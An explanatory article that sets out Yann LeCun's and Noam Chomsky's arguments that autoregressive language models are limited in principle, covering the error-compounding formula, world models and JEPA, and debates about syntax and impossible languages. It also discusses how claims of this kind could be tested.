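# Claims that autoregressive language models are limited in principle, and how later models fared

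## What autoregressive language models are and what an impossibility claim must say

An autoregressive language model produces text one piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities that depend on all the text before it. GPT, Claude and Llama, which most people know through chat assistants, are models of this kind. Between 2022 and 2024 two well-known scholars argued that such models have defects that scaling them up cannot remove. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was then also chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the technology behind these models. He said that the models' errors multiply as an answer gets longer and that text does not contain basic knowledge of the physical world. The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote with two co-authors that the models cannot explain anything and that they learn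 real languages no more easily than languages no human could acquire.

Chomsky's arguments against statistical models of language, first published in 1957, helped turn researchers toward explicit symbolic rules, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Rule-based methods dominated from about 1965 until the early 1990s. Statistical methods then came back, and today's language models descend from them.

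Both men made what can be called impossibility claims. An impossibility claim holds that a kind of system can never do something because of how it works, regardless of its size or training data. To test one, a reader needs to know how the system works and exactly what the claim rules out.

### How a model produces text

The unit of text is the token, which is a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly correspond to words, while other languages break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Each model has a fixed, finite list of tokens, so it can assign a probability to every possible next token.

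The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". This equation is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over sequences. A language model supplies estimates of the factors on the right, which a neural network computes from its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Take the sentence "The kettle is hot." and some made-up probabilities:

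| Text so far | Next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.10 |
| The | kettle | 0.002 |
| The kettle | is | 0.25 |
| The kettle is | hot | 0.20 |
| The kettle is hot | . | 0.50 |

Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives 0.000005, or five in a million. Even an ordinary sentence has a low probability, because a great many other sentences were possible.

Training begins with random parameters and a large body of text. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on their use in physics, gives a typical range of 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ tokens. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the next token and incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. If that token is "hot", a probability of 0.20 gives a penalty of 1.61, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to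 lower the penalty and repeats this over the whole corpus. Nobody has to label the data, since the right answer is already in the text. The same penalties are used to calculate perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The kettle sentence has a perplexity of about 11.5, equivalent to an even choice among 11 or 12 tokens at every step. A model with only this training is called a base model.

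To generate text, the program runs the network on some opening words and samples the next token from the resulting distribution. Suppose that after "The kettle is" the network gives "hot" 0.20, "boiling" 0.15 and "on" 0.12, and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks "hot" if the number is below 0.20 or "boiling" if it is between 0.20 and 0.35. If the number is 0.27, the program appends "boiling" and feeds "The kettle is boiling" back into the network, which computes a new distribution for the next token. The program repeats these steps until it selects a special token that marks the end of the response. A setting called temperature controls how often the program departs from the most probable token.

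This loop never deletes a token. A model can write that its last statement was wrong and continue, but the mistake stays in its input. LeCun's argument that errors compound with length starts from this fact. He described the mechanism in much the same way in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. His critics agree with him about the mechanism but disagree about what follows from it.

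### What developers added to the base model

Base models are poor assistants. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity, a plausible continuation because such requests often come in lists. Developers therefore train base models further, which is called fine-tuning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) divides fine-tuning into supervised learning and reinforcement learning.

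The supervised form includes instruction training, in which developers collect many thousands of instructions with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token, as before. Reinforcement learning uses a score to train the model. In one common version, people compare two responses to the same request, and training makes the one they prefer more likely.

Developers later used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They pick problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, let the model write out its working, and reward the attempts that reach the correct answer. The intermediate steps help because they become input for the model's later predictions. To give the product of 17 and 24 immediately, a model must compute it in a single prediction step, but if it first writes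 that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, it only has to add two numbers already in its input.

A model also uses tools by generating tokens. The tokens name an action, such as a search with a query, and an outside program carries out the action and inserts the result into the text. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which a model has to find out which other device controls the program that the Apple Remote was made for. It searches for the remote and learns that the program is called Front Row. Its search for "Front Row" finds no such page, so it picks "Front Row (software)" from the list of similar titles and finds the answer, the keyboard function keys. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the model is still predicting tokens, with actions added to the set of things it can generate.

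A separate vision network commonly converts pictures and video into a list of vectors that resemble those for text tokens, and the language model takes them in alongside the words. LeCun's definition of the autoregressive class covers this case, because he counts image patches and speech segments as tokens (*Objective-Driven AI*, lecture slides, 2024).

Instruction training, reinforcement learning, tools and image input change the probabilities or the input, but the model still generates one token at a time. Search is harder to classify. In some systems, a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. The model still generates each candidate token by token, but the choice among them happens outside that process. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun calls such systems "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models).

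### What a claim must fix before anyone can test it

A testable impossibility claim must specify the class of system, the behaviour that class will never show, and the conditions under which observers should look for it.

An impossibility claim must say which systems it covers, because "language model" can mean a base model, a reasoning model or a model with a search engine and a camera. LeCun's recorded remarks leave this unclear. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), an attendee's notes on a talk he gave in May 2023, attributes the problem to autoregression and adds that a planner or a chain of thought on top could solve it, though this may be the attendee's own interpretation. A reasoning model's success could refute a claim about everything that generates tokens in sequence, but not one about base models alone, and whether reasoning models belong in the class is still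 in dispute. Either reading is legitimate, but the proponent must choose one before seeing the results. Otherwise, the proponent could exclude any system that succeeds.

The behaviour has to be something an observer can check. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) gave a good example in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, where they wrote that a language model may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can talk to John. Anyone can put that sentence to a model and read the reply. But the words "may well" weaken the test, because a correct answer does not strictly contradict the claim.

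Other claims in the same debate are about understanding. In March 2023 LeCun argued the "yes" side in the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness's debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Someone can hold that view and still expect a model with no senses to answer every question about kettles correctly without knowing what a kettle is. The view may be right, and it matters to philosophers, but test scores can't count for or against it until its holders say which behaviour a system without grounding could not produce. Chomsky and colleagues likewise call successful prediction without explanation "pseudoscience", so for them a correct prediction is not evidence of intelligence. They also wrote, of human thought, "To be right, it must be possible to be wrong", a standard that applies equally to claims about machines.

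The conditions in an impossibility claim include the number of attempts, the time and tools allowed, and the success rate required. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Whether that counts as being able to solve the problem depends on the conditions stated. They should also cover variants of the question. LeCun told Manyika that models can look very capable and then fail on something basic because their training did not include that version of it.

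### "Never" and "not yet"

Many sentences that sound like impossibility claims describe only the models of their day. Chomsky and colleagues wrote of "ineradicable defects", which is a claim about all future versions. LeCun made both kinds of claim, sometimes within minutes of each other. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said that models with vision do not really understand intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment". Asked whether predicting words could yield a model of how the world works, he answered "most probably no". In his slides from the same month, he wrote that the growth of errors is not fixable "without a major redesign", which leaves open how large a change counts as major. A fair test must treat each claim as neither stronger nor weaker than its author's wording.

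A single clear case of a model in the class doing B refutes the claim "No model of this class will ever do B." A hundred models failing at B would make the claim more plausible but wouldn't prove it, because the next model may succeed. To prove it, a proponent needs an argument based on how these models work, and critics can then examine its premises directly.

However, a clear success counts against a claim only if it matches what was claimed. One correct answer to a four-option question proves little, because guessing is right a quarter of the time. One flawless long answer doesn't refute the claim that models cannot be reliable over long answers, which has to be tested by measuring how often they succeed. Other claims are comparisons, such as the claim by Chomsky and colleagues that models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. A consistent difference in difficulty would be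 evidence against it.

### Test questions that leak into training data

A later model's correct answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the question in training. Developers of open language models train them mainly on snapshots of the entire web, according to Jurafsky and Martin. A critic who publishes a question that current models get wrong therefore puts it where developers will collect data for the next models, often next to the right answer and a discussion of it. The sentence about stubborn John appeared in the New York Times with its correct reading in brackets, and at least one university website carries the full essay. When a later model interprets the sentence correctly, it may have learned the grammar or it may be repeating the article. Outsiders usually cannot tell which by inspection, because companies do not disclose how they train their closed models.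 Developers may also write correct answers to well-known failures into their fine-tuning data, and a model with a search engine can find the page.

Textbooks therefore require testing a model on examples it did not see in training. Researchers can write new items with the same structure ("The clerk is too busy to argue with"), change the numbers in a problem, keep questions private, or use problems that nobody had solved when training ended. Leakage of test answers into the training data casts doubt only on successes. If a model fails on a question whose answer was in its training data, the failure is stronger evidence of a limitation, because the question should have been easier.

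### The claims, by date

- 2022, LeCun: text does not contain the fact that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so no model trained on text will learn it, however powerful.
- March 2023, Chomsky and colleagues: language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones.
- March 2023, Chomsky and colleagues: they cannot explain the rules of English syntax and may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to".
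- March 2023, Chomsky and colleagues: they describe and predict, but cannot give causal explanations.
- March 2023, LeCun at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness: meaning and understanding require sensory grounding.
- May 2023, LeCun's talk at Northeastern: generated answers diverge exponentially from correct ones, and the current architecture cannot fix this.
- May 2023, LeCun's talk at Northeastern: in five years no one in their right mind will use autoregressive models.
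- July 2023, lecture slides by LeCun (2023): language models have no common sense and cannot plan their answers.
- March 2024, lecture slides by LeCun: they are not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or the use of tools such as calculators and search engines.
- March 2024, LeCun on the Lex Fridman Podcast: predicting words most probably cannot produce a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of an action.

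## LeCun's case against autoregressive models

LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive models is a short probability calculation. He presented it on March 24, 2023, at a debate on sensory grounding held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of Japanese notes, reproduces online posts in which he summarised it. Over the next year he added that these models spend the same amount of computation on every token and do not plan an answer before they start writing. He wants to replace them with systems that plan.

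### The two trees

Every possible answer to a question is a path through a tree. At the root, the model has read the question but written nothing. The root has a branch for each token the model could write first, each of those branches splits again for the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers. The correct answers form a much smaller tree inside this one.

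A model starts inside the smaller tree, because an empty answer can still become a correct one. Suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. An answer that begins "Water boils at" can still end correctly. If the next token is "90", the answer has left the smaller tree, at least if nothing written later can repair it. LeCun uses e for the probability that any one token takes the answer out. The chance of staying in is 1 − e for one token and (1 − e)² for two, so for an answer of n tokens it is:

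P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Each additional token multiplies the chance of a correct answer by the same number below one, so the chance shrinks exponentially. LeCun's slides give no value for e, but some illustrative values show how much depends on it:

| Risk per token (e) | Correct after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | Length at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 69 tokens |
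| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 6,930 tokens |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 69,300 tokens |

A 90% chance of a correct 10,000-token answer therefore requires an e of about 0.00001, or roughly one fatal error per 100,000 tokens.

The table also shows that a tenfold cut in e allows an answer ten times as long at the same reliability. Under the formula, any autoregressive model with a fixed e above zero fails at some length, and that length is greater for models with a lower e. In his 2023 posts, LeCun accepted that training lowers e and that reinforcement learning from human feedback may lower it too. He claimed that training cannot bring e to zero, and that only a non-autoregressive model would escape the exponential decline. On the slide he concluded more broadly that autoregressive models are "doomed", that nobody can make them factual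 or non-toxic, and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

### What the formula assumes

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), an experiment write-up on a Stanford University website, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one. LeCun conceded in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that independence is "a very strong assumption". His Harvard slides from the same month show the formula without that caveat.

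The argument can work even if errors at different tokens are not independent. Let e₁ be the risk that the first token makes a correct answer impossible, e₂ the risk that the second token does so if the first did not, and so on. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), however the errors depend on one another. If none of these risks ever drops below 0.01%, that chance is at most 0.9999ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. So LeCun needs a reason why the risk per token cannot keep falling toward zero as an answer gets longer.

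Fridman asked whether the truth, being common in the training data, might pull a model back toward correct answers. LeCun said no, because training can cover only a tiny part of all possible prompts. He said developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining questions are too varied to cover. As examples, he described models producing nonsense when someone inserts a random string of characters into a prompt or swaps a few English words for their equivalents in another language. These cases support a high e, the chance of error at each token, on unusual prompts. They are weaker evidence that errors build up with length, since a model could fail on strange questions and still give a long, correct answer to an ordinary one.

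*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a supporter of LeCun's who tied the problem more directly to length. Training text comes from people, but a model generating an answer continues text that it partly wrote itself. The supporter argued that each new token moves this text a little further from anything in the training data, so the model's predictions should get worse as the answer grows. In this version of the argument, e rises with length, which can be tested by comparing error rates early and late in long outputs.

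The assumption about recovery depends on what counts as a correct answer. If a correct answer may include a slip that is later corrected, the slip stays within the smaller tree, and e covers only errors after which no continuation can lead to a correct answer. If every slip counts as an error, e is larger, but the formula then treats as wrong an answer that a reader would accept. LeCun's slides do not specify which reading applies, and much of the later dispute over the formula depends on which one is used.

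### Fixed computation and no plan

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, LeCun also argued that language models reason only in a "very, very primitive" way. To produce one token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers (he gave 36 and 92 as examples), so the computation behind an answer is proportional to the number of tokens in it. A model that must reply "yes" or "no" therefore uses the same amount of computation whether the question is easy, hard or undecidable, whereas people spend longer on harder problems.

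This argument applies to what a model can work out within one token, but not over an answer of unrestricted length. LeCun said in the interview that the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens. Reasoning models use this extra computation when they write out their intermediate steps, or chain of thought.

LeCun's other complaint was that language models do not decide what they are going to say before they say it. He told Fridman that when he thinks about a mathematical concept, his thinking does not depend on whether he will express it in French or English, and that imagining a water bottle rotated 90 degrees involves no language at all. He said people form a thought and then find words for it, while a language model produces one word after another, like someone who answers a question while concentrating on something else. He used the psychologists' terms System 1 for such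 automatic responses and System 2 for deliberate planning. On his Harvard slides, he compared the models at best to Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the brain regions most closely tied to language, and asked what would serve as the prefrontal cortex.

Fridman objected that producing one token at a time might be enough if the network choosing the tokens had a good internal model of the world. LeCun replied that this assumes the network has one, which is the central question in the planning argument. A network could represent where a sentence is heading and still output only its next word, so producing one token at a time does not by itself show that the network does not plan. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or devise tasks that it would fail without planning.

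### Planning with a world model

LeCun laid out his alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which predates the slide with the formula. Its central part is a world model. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported, he explained that the model can be given an imagined action, which is what matters for planning.

A machine can plan with a world model by predicting the results of actions before taking them. Suppose it has to move a bottle to the left side of a table. It encodes what it sees, proposes a sequence of movements, and uses the world model to predict where the bottle would end up. A cost function computes how far that is from the goal. The machine adjusts the movements to lower the cost, repeats the process until the predicted result is good enough, and then acts. Engineers call this model predictive control and have used it for rocket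 trajectories since the 1960s. They wrote the equations for the rocket by hand, whereas LeCun wants a machine to learn its model from observation.

He proposed the same procedure for answering questions. A network scores how well a candidate answer fits the question, with zero for a good fit and larger numbers for worse ones. The system starts with a rough answer as a list of numbers, which LeCun calls an abstract representation, and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the score. Once the score is low enough, a simple decoder turns the numbers into words. A harder question can take more rounds of adjustment, and the system evaluates its whole answer before it writes the first word. LeCun considers this far more efficient than having a language model write many complete answers and then picking the best one.

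Learning a world model from video is difficult because most of what happens in a video is unpredictable. LeCun's example is a camera panning across a room. A model might predict that a wall will come into view, but it cannot predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. Language models assign a probability to each token in a finite list, but nobody knows how to assign useful probabilities to all possible video frames. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to learn from video by predicting pixels, and that it had been "a complete failure".

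His answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the video version, V-JEPA, the training procedure hides the same region in each of about 16 frames. One encoder converts the full clip into a representation, and a second, nearly identical encoder does the same for the clip with the region hidden. A predictor network learns to compute the first representation from the second. Since the error is the difference between the predicted and actual representations, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. For example, it can record that leaves are moving but not the position of each leaf.

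The encoder could also give every clip the same representation, a failure called collapse, which would make prediction perfect but useless. One remedy is to train the network to keep the representations of different images apart, but LeCun prefers methods that push the encoder to retain as much information as possible about its input. To turn a JEPA into a world model, developers also feed the predictor an action, such as a 10-degree turn of a steering wheel, and train it to predict the representation of what the camera records next. In *World Models*, the slides for his Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video and lists robot planning among its uses.

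This design still uses autoregression. The decoder that LeCun described to Fridman is autoregressive. According to the Brown slides, a system that plans several steps ahead also applies the world model "auto-regressively in representation space", feeding each predicted state back in to predict the next. Errors can build up there too, and LeCun writes on the same slides that detailed predictions become inaccurate over long ranges. He therefore proposes a hierarchy of models, which he considers necessary for complex plans. Higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport and catch a plane. A lower level works out how to get to the street and find a taxi, and the traveller replans along the way. In March 2024 he said that nobody knew how to train such a hierarchy. In *World Models*, a June 2026 talk at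 ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) still called the problem "completely open".

LeCun also claims that such systems would be safer. Developers could add guardrails, which are extra cost functions that penalise harmful outcomes, and he said at ETH Zurich that nobody could jailbreak a system that has to minimise them. This is true only if the guardrails describe harm correctly and the world model predicts it. He had told Fridman that a planning system can go wrong if its objective does not match what its designers wanted or if its world model is inaccurate.

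### What LeCun kept and what he dropped

The formula stayed on LeCun's slides for at least two and a half years. It appears in LeCun (2024), the slides for a January lecture at the University of Washington, and in the Harvard deck two months later. By the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, he had added the words "assuming independence of errors". MCnad quotes and disputes this qualifier in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, a post on a software company's blog. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a talk at New York University on September 10, 2025, LeCun (2025) kept the formula and the qualifier, and still called the models doomed and the problem unfixable without a major redesign. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that he ended by advising anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models.

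LeCun made all these arguments while working at Meta, which built the autoregressive Llama models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he was leaving. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. He now has a commercial interest in world models, though he had argued for them for years before founding the company.

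LeCun's April 2026 Brown slides omit the formula he had once used to argue that these models were doomed. It is also absent from the three limitations of language models he named in his 2026 conversation with Manyika: they try to predict unpredictable detail, they lack a world model to plan with, and no developer can train them on every question. The slides give no reason for the omission, which does not necessarily mean he has retracted the argument.

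LeCun kept the argument about fixed computation but changed its emphasis. At ETH Zurich he said that developers get a language model to reason by tricking it into generating more tokens, whereas people reason internally. In September 2026, at the computer vision conference ECCV, he again described chain of thought as a way to compensate for the lack of reasoning within a single token, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese transcript of the talk. This criticism is about how the models reach their answers, and it is much harder to test than a claim that they cannot reach them.

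In his 2026 talks, LeCun put most emphasis on the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him in Paris in July calling language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data. At ECCV he said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, however well models score in mathematics and programming. He had listed mathematics among the models' weaknesses in March 2024, but in Seoul on October 12 he said that next-word prediction works very well in both fields because their sequences are predictable, as IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports from the Korea Herald. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) reports from the same event that he now saw the gap as physical cause and effect. He said AI can prove theorems, but robots struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do untaught.

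LeCun had made the argument about the physical world since 2022, so he was not switching to a new one. But different evidence would refute each claim. The formula applies to any long answer, including a proof or a computer program, so if models can reliably produce these at length, that is evidence that e, the chance of an error at each token, is too small to matter. It does not test the claim about robots and sensors.

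### Forecasts

LeCun has given few dates for his predictions. According to the attendee's notes from Northeastern, he predicted that sensible people would give up autoregressive models within five years, by May 2028. In March 2024 he told Fridman that "over the next few years" many systems would plan before answering, and that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. Reasoning models now work through a problem before they answer, but they are still autoregressive. If working through a problem counts as planning, he correctly predicted the ability but not the blueprint. Otherwise, the systems he forecast are not yet in general use.

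LeCun's later predictions have no deadline. In December 2025 he said "It's just never going to work" about the plan to reach superintelligence by scaling up language models with more synthetic data and further training (quoted in the description of The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, 2025). In a New York Times interview in January 2026, he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). In Seoul he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world.

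## Chomsky's case against language models

While LeCun's arguments concern what machines can do, Chomsky cared mainly about science, and asked whether a language model can teach anyone how people acquire and use language. The best-known version of his case appeared in the New York Times on March 8, 2023, under the names of Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts, and Jeffrey Watumull, a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. In an interview that May, *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For* (Chomsky and Polychroniou, 2023), Chomsky credited Watumull as the actual author and described himself and Roberts as consultants who agreed with the article.

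### Explanation and prediction

Chomsky and colleagues use a falling apple to distinguish description, prediction and explanation. "The apple falls," said after letting go of it, is a description. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds what would happen in other cases and why, for example that any such object would fall, and that this one would not have fallen without gravity. Explaining something therefore means ruling out possibilities. They argue that machine learning stops at description and prediction because it posits no causal mechanisms or physical laws.

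Chomsky and his co-authors argue that a high success rate does not make a model an explanation. They quote the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists seek powerful and improbable theories rather than highly probable ones. Aristotle's theory that apples fall because the earth is their natural place does not explain why the earth is their natural place. Einstein's theory that mass bends space-time sounds far less likely, but it gives a reason for the fall. A system that could fit any data rules nothing out, so on this view its success with the actual data explains nothing.

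Chomsky had made the point in May 2022, in an email about OpenAI's GPT-3 that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*. He imagined a physicist whose two-word theory, "Anything goes", accommodates both every law of nature and everything impossible. He wrote that GPT-3 works as well or better on data from impossible languages, which have rules that no human language uses.

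Chomsky's argument infers how easily a system learns from what it can learn. But a system that could eventually learn any pattern might still learn some much faster than others, and researchers could compare those differences with the human distinction between possible and impossible languages. His conclusion requires the stronger premise that models learn both kinds of language equally well, which only experiments can establish.

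### The linguistics behind the argument

Chomsky distinguishes competence, the knowledge of a language stored in a speaker's brain, from performance, the use of that knowledge in speaking, listening and thinking. A listener who loses track of a very long sentence still knows the grammar but has run out of short-term memory, which limits performance. Recorded speech and text are products of performance, so they contain slips and deliberate rule-breaking, and they omit countless sentences that the grammar allows but nobody has had reason to produce. Linguists therefore construct sentences and ask speakers to judge them. Chomsky told Polychroniou that even the largest collection of ordinary data, which is all a base model is trained on, is misleading about competence.

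Such judgments show that rules of syntax depend on the structure of a sentence rather than on counting words. To turn "The kettle is hot" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A longer sentence offers a choice:

*The kettle that is whistling is hot.*

To turn "The kettle that is whistling is hot" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front, giving "Is the kettle that is whistling hot?" Moving the first gives "Is the kettle that whistling is hot?", which no English speaker accepts. But always moving the second "is" fails for "The kettle is hot because the stove is on". The speaker has to find the verb of the main clause, which requires treating "the kettle that is whistling" as a single unit. Reversing the order of the words would be a very simple rule that ignores such units, but Marcus notes that no language forms questions that way.

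Short questions such as "Is the kettle hot?" fit the wrong rule, "move the first 'is'", just as well as the right one. If a child hears mainly short questions and still settles on the right rule, something besides the input must be guiding the choice. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. In *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), Chomsky supported it with the linguist Charles Yang's statistical studies of what children hear. According to Zipf's law, a few words make up much of any stretch of speech and most words are rare, so a child rarely or never hears many combinations of words. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) wrote that language models learn from several orders of magnitude more data than children do, and called children's success with so little the central mystery of language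 learning.

Chomsky's answer to the mystery is universal grammar, an inborn constraint on which languages a human can acquire. In one version, all languages share the same principles and differ only in a limited number of settings, such as whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. A child then only has to find the settings. *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language* (Bever, Chomsky and two colleagues, 2023) says that children do this quickly from a few telling sentences, without gradual induction from large amounts of data.

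Chomsky has also used the term "universal grammar" more loosely. In a 2023 podcast, *ChatGPT, Universal Grammar and the Human Mind* (Chomsky and Marusca), he said that an infant picks language out of the surrounding noise while a chimpanzee in the same room hears only noise, and that universal grammar is the theory of whatever makes the difference. Hardly anyone would deny that infants have some such capacity, but his critics doubt that it is specific to language. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, accepted that any learner needs restrictions to generalize from limited data, but argued that these need not have evolved for language. He also cited the linguist Geoffrey Pullum's finding that sentences supposedly missing from the input are fairly common.

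If universal grammar rules some languages out, there must be languages that children could not acquire normally. People may still be able to learn these "impossible" languages in other ways. Bever and colleagues grant that people can master a rule based on a word's position in the sentence. They cite a 2003 brain-imaging study by Musso and colleagues, in which learning a real foreign language activated Broca's area, a language region, whereas learning an impossible rule activated only areas used for general problem-solving. People can apparently learn such a rule as they would solve a puzzle, so a model that eventually learns one is doing something people can also do.

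### "Colorless green ideas"

Chomsky had argued against statistical models of language 66 years before the essay, using two strings of words:

1. *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.*
2. *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.*

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. The linguist Jon Sprouse and co-authors write that English speakers reject the second, read it aloud in a flat tone like a list, and struggle to remember it. In 1957 Chomsky wrote that neither string, nor any part of either, had probably ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English.

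Manning (2003) lists two further objections that Chomsky raised. The first is that "New York" occurs more often in text than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar. The second is that probabilities describe the language people produce, while linguists want to describe the knowledge in speakers' heads. By the late 1960s Chomsky was calling the probability of a sentence, which today's language models estimate, an entirely useless notion under any known interpretation.

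Pereira, then at AT&T's research laboratory, identified an unstated assumption in the 1957 argument, that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. This is true of a model that only counts. If "green ideas" never occurs in a million sentences, such a model gives zero probability to the phrase and to every sentence containing it. But statisticians can reserve some probability for unseen events, a technique called smoothing. I. J. Good had published such a method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

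Pereira then tested the claim with a model that predicts each word from the word before it, by way of 16 hidden classes:

p(next word | current word) = Σ p(class | current word) × p(next word | class)

The sum runs over the 16 classes. Training adjusts the classes to fit the text, with no one specifying them, so words that appear in similar surroundings tend to share classes. Even if "green ideas" never appears in the training text, "green" may appear before other plural nouns and "ideas" after other adjectives, which lets the model give the pair a reasonable probability. The classes also keep the model small. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 2.5 billion entries, while this model needs about 1.6 million numbers.

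After training on newspaper text, the model gave the grammatical string a probability about 200,000 times that of the reversed one. Sprouse and co-authors, who defend a Chomskyan view of grammar, concede that the argument fails for this pair. They calculated probabilities from three-word sequences and found the grammatical string about 38 times as probable as the reversed one.

By testing a working model on the two strings, Pereira refuted the claim that every statistical model must treat them alike. Probability still does not measure grammaticality, since a long grammatical sentence full of rare words can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one made of common words. Chomsky's objection that probability and grammaticality differ therefore still holds, but he wrongly attributed a weakness of the simplest statistical models to all of them.

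### Sorting the essay's claims

The 2023 essay mixes claims that an experimenter could check with others that no result would settle.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | Behavior, hedged | Consistently correct readings of new sentences of the same form |
| They cannot explain the rules of English syntax | Behavior | Correct explanations of sentences absent from the training data |
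| They can predict that an apple will fall but cannot explain why | Behavior, if giving an explanation counts as explaining | Correct answers about causes and alternatives in unfamiliar cases |
| They learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones | Learning | A consistent difference in difficulty during training |
| Their predictions will "always" be superficial and dubious | Thesis about their nature | None specified |
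| Their defects are "ineradicable" | Thesis about their nature | None specified |
| Correct prediction without explanation is "pseudoscience" | Standard for science | None, since it is a definition |

Chomsky and colleagues proposed a reason why a program might misread the stubborn-John example, which makes the example more useful than a bare prediction. In "John ate an apple", dropping the object gives "John ate", which still means that John ate something. A program that treated "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" the same way would misread "John is too stubborn to talk to". Chomsky and colleagues hedged both the error and the reason for it, writing that a program "might" draw the analogy. They did not hedge their claim that models cannot explain the rules, so that claim is fairer to test.

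The apple is a poor test item because many textbooks explain why apples fall. A test of the underlying claim has to use unfamiliar events.

The essay also describes Watumull asking ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. ChatGPT summarized the arguments on both sides and declined to give its own view. The three took this as "moral indifference" and concluded that such programs are constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint. But they also wrote that programmers had restricted ChatGPT's answers on controversial subjects. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence about what a next-token predictor can do, since the developers could have trained it to take sides.

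The essay cited a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers for its claim about impossible languages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025). Other researchers, including Wang and Ma in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), have since repeated the comparison with newer kinds of network.

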